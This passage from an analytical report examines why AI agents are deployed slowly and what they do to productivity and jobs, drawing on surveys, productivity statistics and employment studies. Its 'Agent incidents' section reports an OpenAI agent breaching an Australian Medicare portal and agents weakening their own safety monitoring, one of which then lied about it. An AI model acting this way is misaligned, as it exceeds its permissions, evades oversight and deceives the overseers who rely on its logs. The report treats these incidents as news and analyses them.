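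The limit would rise to nine agents per person if each agent ran for 16 minutes at a time, or if each run needed one minute of attention instead of two. But longer runs contain more steps, so they are more likely to go wrong and usually take longer to check. They help only if agents also become more reliable or checking becomes faster. Raising the limit may not be worth the trouble, since Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, as Lorin Hochstein pointed out.

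### Agent incidents

Companies also hold agents back because some have taken serious actions that nobody asked for. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

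On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence at a task but said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These cases are more troubling than the Medicare breach for a company that wants to leave agents alone and read the logs later, because that kind of supervision depends on the monitoring staying on and agents reporting accurately.

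Calculating a failure rate from the nineteen cases would require knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out, but the rate must be tiny. A low rate is reassuring only if the business can tolerate the worst case. A clinic could accept an agent that double-books one appointment in 10,000, but could hardly accept one that publishes the patient list once in 10,000 runs. The clinic can reduce the possible damage by giving the agent access only to free appointment times, though the agent will then be able to do less.

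### VentureBeat's survey on unreviewed changes

VentureBeat's August 2026 survey suggests that organisations became more cautious over the summer. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July.

The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were still working towards it. Plumb doesn't split the July figure this way, so what the headline called a fall in "trust" may reflect organisations dropping their plans without withdrawing permission from any agents that had it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

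The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16% of them deployed no autonomous agents, so the 56% figure is based on roughly 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nine percentage points. Plumb gives no sample size for July, but describes the rise in the share of respondents keeping human approval as statistically significant.

The lack of random sampling is a bigger concern than chance. Both samples consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer, and different people answered each time. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, against 44% in July), but that can't explain the fall. These buyers were keener than average on unreviewed changes in both months, and their figure also dropped, from 88% to 61%. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies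 rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways the survey didn't record.

The incidents may have contributed to the fall, but the Medicare breach almost certainly didn't, because even the Australian government learned of it only after the survey. The safest conclusion is that about a third of the organisations in this audience that run autonomous agents let some of those agents change live systems without review, and that enthusiasm for going further did not grow over the summer.

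### Integration, cost and liability

A benchmark gives an agent everything it needs in one place, whereas in an office much of the necessary information is in old emails or in somebody's head. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and notes that someone familiar with the project might need less time. A dental receptionist, for example, may know that one dentist never takes new patients on Fridays. Before an agent can take over her bookings, somebody has to write such rules down, connect the agent to the clinic's software and decide what it may change. A better model shortens this work but does not remove it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will change more slowly than models.

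Cost is a serious obstacle for some uses. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. The Remote Labor Index's budgets allow a rough comparison with human pay. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, compared with a median of $200 and an average of just under $600 for a freelancer. The true cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. But the calculation also omits the client's time spent rejecting five failures for every success. As success rates rise and models get cheaper, agents could cost less than freelancers for this work within a year or two.

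Liability gives organisations a reason to keep a person involved even when an agent performs well. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that lets an agent issue refunds or approve treatment can expect to be held responsible for the results. If a named employee checked the decision, the company can more easily show that it took care.

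### Weighing the causes

Most of the usual obstacles to deployment hardly apply to OpenAI's researchers. They know the tools well, their employer makes the models and spends heavily on running them, and a failed experiment won't lead to a customer lawsuit. Even so, agents completed fewer than half of the researchers' tasks of two to four hours without help. Unreliability on real work is therefore probably the largest single cause of the gap, and the one that is hardest to see in benchmark results.

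The next obstacle is limited human attention, largely because agents are unreliable and people have to check their work. At Anthropic, where agents write most of the code, attention already seems to limit how much agents can usefully do. Most companies have not reached that point, and their bigger obstacles are probably connecting agents to their systems and reorganising the work, although no study has compared how much each cause matters.

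Trust matters most at the last step, when a firm lets an agent act alone instead of only preparing work. That trust can grow or fall quickly, and one public accident could lead many firms to restore approvals they had dropped. Cost seems likely to be the first obstacle to fade. Liability is likely to last longest in medicine, finance and law, where somebody has to answer for a decision even if the agent is rarely wrong.

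## Effects on output and employment

Sam Altman forecast that in 2025 agents might "materially change the output of companies." Companies that use AI heavily report producing more, but national statistics don't yet clearly show a gain. The most consistent effect on jobs is reduced hiring, particularly of juniors. Much of this evidence covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how much agents contributed.

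### Interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies range from start-ups built around AI to law firms, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. The researchers listed each company's separate uses of AI. Where an interviewee had explained whether and how a use helped, they classified it by the kind of gain.

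According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the main gain was more output in 55% of these uses and lower costs in 19%. Only 7% directly benefited employees, nearly always by making their work less tedious. Just 1% gave them more rest. The remaining 19% presumably includes uses with no clear gain.

These are shares of uses, not of companies or money, so a script that tidies one manager's spreadsheet counts as much as an agent that checks all of a company's documents. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about half of the uses in the "more output" category sped up or extended work that a company already did, while the other half improved its products or created new ones. By the interviewees' own account, a little over a quarter of all the uses therefore changed what a company offered its customers, which is the closest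 match to Altman's wording.

Layoffs were rare among the companies covered in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026). Two had dismissed people because automation had eliminated their positions, and five had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. But two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and fewer said they were hiring more. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from leaving jobs unfilled when people resigned. Nine companies had also cut back on contractors, many of them overseas, and one financial firm dropped more than 100.

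One company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. An agent can reduce hiring this much without replacing most of the reviewers' work. For example, a company with 100 reviewers that expects 50% more documents next year would normally hire 50 people. If the agent makes each reviewer 45% faster, the company needs only 103 or 104 reviewers, so it keeps all its current reviewers and hires three or four more.

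The company had hoped to double each reviewer's output. Some reviewers could now finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade reviewers to accept twice the workload and considered offering them gift cards.

Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, not to represent the economy. All of them were its customers, so a company that had tried Claude and given up would not be included. The hiring results also depend on interviewees guessing how many people their company would have hired without AI, and a manager may credit AI with a hiring freeze that weak sales would have caused anyway. Neely thinks the results fit what the finance chief of ServiceNow, a business software company, told investors in October about efficiency gains: "we're able to not hire as many people". ServiceNow also sells AI, so its statement is not independent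 confirmation.

### Measured output and estimated time savings

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers a total of 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's. A later METR experiment suggested a speed-up, but METR considered that result unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. The first trial is therefore poor evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust unchecked estimates of time saved.

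Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its engineers and researchers estimated their productivity gain from Claude at 50%. They also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. This additional work adds to output, but it is probably worth less on average than the work people would have done anyway. For example, an engineer who now builds a dashboard for every experiment has produced more software, but the extra dashboards might be worth little to the company.

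In October 2026 Wilmers and colleagues went beyond such estimates by using Anthropic's business records. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the link can't be explained by adopters having been more productive from the start. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had more to do, and demand for Claude was growing quickly, which makes sales easier to close.

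The most relevant outside study, *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* by the economist Suproteem Sarkar (2025), uses records from Cursor, a popular coding tool. After Cursor's maker made its agent the default way of working, organisations that already used the tool merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at organisations that did not use it. The study is about agents specifically and has a comparison group, both of which are rare. However, merged pull requests are a step towards a product and do not measure sales, and organisations that adopt new tools early may have been growing faster for other reasons.

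Studies of employment and pay have found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving around 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the result applies to chatbots and not to agents, but it shows that workers can save time without a detectable change in their pay or hours.

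No independent study has yet convincingly linked agents to a company's sales or profits.

### Productivity across the economy

Labour productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output divided by the hours people work. In the third quarter of 2026, American productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate, 3.6%, a month earlier.

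An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year, so it magnifies small changes. Growth in the quarter itself was about 1.2%. Growth over four quarters, a steadier measure, was 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Average productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
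| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown clearly faster in the latest period than in the 2010s, but its growth is ordinary for the past 80 years. The period also began three years before ChatGPT's release, and productivity has grown only slightly faster in the past year than over the whole period.

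The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who once led the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, believes a small gain from AI is beginning to appear. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calls the signs "debatable and not large". He wrote this in November, before the upward revision, but a revision to one quarter is unlikely to settle the matter. In July he had told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which productivity grew by roughly 14%.

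Furman's more precise figures concern spending. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are not evidence that agents have made companies more productive, because a new data centre adds to GDP whether or not it runs agents.

Staff economists at the Federal Reserve are more sceptical. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who did most of their analysis in June, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity was small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle.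 When demand is strong, companies get more out of the staff and equipment they already have. A warehouse that ships 10% more parcels with the same crew counts as more productive in the statistics, even if its methods haven't changed.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the most prominent optimist, argued that a lift-off had begun and that productivity growth had doubled in 2025, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Weeks later, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Both estimates came before the official figures. Economists disagreed widely about a year that had just ended, which suggests that an effect would have to be large before everyone could see it.

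### Why gains could be missing from the data

The simplest reason is that few companies use AI much. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use it and gained significantly. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Others are temporarily less productive, because they have hired people to find uses for AI but have seen little benefit yet. Economists call this pattern, in which an early loss is followed by a gain, a J-curve.

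Suppose companies that produce 10% of national output have become 15% more productive, while companies that produce another 20% have become 3% less productive. The net gain is 0.9% of national output (1.5% minus 0.6%). Spread over two years, this would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for the past year by almost as much in a single month.

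Many gains also require changes elsewhere in the company. One equipment maker that Anthropic interviewed found that AI could easily translate its product's controls into ten languages, but it abandoned the idea because it had no staff who could support customers in those languages. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that 71% of executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion regard their organisation's readiness as the main limit on what AI can do for them, while only 11% blame the technology. Executives may, however, underrate technical problems that their staff deal with.

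People spend some of the time that agents save on checking and coordination. Interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that take seconds to send and perhaps a quarter of an hour to understand. In one case an employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. At Anthropic, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, though a fast-growing company might have more meetings anyway. Anthropic has also estimated that AI might add 1.8% a year to national labour productivity over a decade, but iAfrica reports that the company lowered this to between 1% and 1.2% after allowing for the extra work around unreliable systems. These figures are projections based on how people use Claude.

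Employees may also keep the gains for themselves. One executive found that staff were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that people at some of the firm's companies were in effect working half days. If employees finish the same work and record the same hours, measured productivity doesn't change, even though the agent has saved time and the employees are better off.

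If workers secretly take the time they save as leisure, the gain is real but the statistics miss it. Early adopters' gains will become visible if other companies follow them. Time lost to meetings and checking cancels part of the gain, so that part would not appear even in better statistics.

### Call-centre jobs

Call centres are one of the first places to look for signs that agents are replacing workers on a large scale. Call-centre employment has fallen slightly in the United States and grown quickly in the Philippines.

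The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by just under 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by April 2026, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Between 30% and 45% of staff at American contact centres leave each year, so an employer could shrink its workforce by 4% within weeks by not replacing those who left. That would fit the pattern of reduced hiring and few layoffs that Anthropic's interviewees described.

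Call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled to two million between 2016 and 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also found overseas call-centre employment rising quickly. Some economists think AI is increasing demand for this labour because, as each worker handles more calls, service becomes cheaper and companies offer more of it. The Philippine growth is weak support for this, because ChatGPT did not exist for most of those years.

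Offshoring could account for some of the American decline, since a job that moves from Ohio to Manila disappears from American figures whether or not AI is involved. The American and Philippine figures are therefore not enough to determine whether AI has reduced the total number of call-centre jobs.

Contact Center Pipeline dates the start of the American decline to 2024, when AI was becoming more widespread. Salesforce introduced its platform for building agents that September. Agents may well have contributed to the decline, as the reductions in Salesforce's own support staff suggest, but the employment figures don't separate their effect from that of simpler chatbots or other software.

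### Entry-level hiring

In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Faisal). Nothing on that scale has happened, but several studies have found that young people are doing worse in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed ones. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment in the first group fell by 13% relative to the second. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no similar fall. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, so it can't have arisen only because struggling companies employed more people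 in exposed occupations.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) compared companies that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI with companies that had not. Junior employment fell at the companies that had advertised from 2023 onwards, mainly because they hired fewer people. This supports what Anthropic's customers said, using data from far more companies and without relying on managers' explanations. However, companies that advertise for AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways.

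Some of Anthropic's interviewees described how AI has affected junior jobs. One company decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's data themselves. Junior positions have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's own technical hiring. A law firm that began using AI to draft some documents instead had junior lawyers review the drafts alongside senior lawyers, so that the juniors would still learn to recognise a good draft.

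Other causes are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, had hired heavily during the pandemic. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that companies blaming layoffs on AI were mostly using it as an excuse for having hired too many people. An executive at one such company had told him that it was "right-sizing". Overhiring may explain many layoffs, but it doesn't easily explain why employers cut back on the youngest workers in exposed occupations and kept the older ones. Carollo and colleagues judged AI's overall effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed, which is compatible with a substantial effect on one small group.

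AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations, but the evidence that agents contributed is much weaker. Most of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured came before coding agents were widely used, when programmers mainly had chatbots and code-completion tools. Payroll records from 2026 would be a better test. If agents have a larger effect than the earlier tools did, junior employment should have fallen fastest since the end of 2025, when coding agents became much more reliable, and at the companies that used them most.
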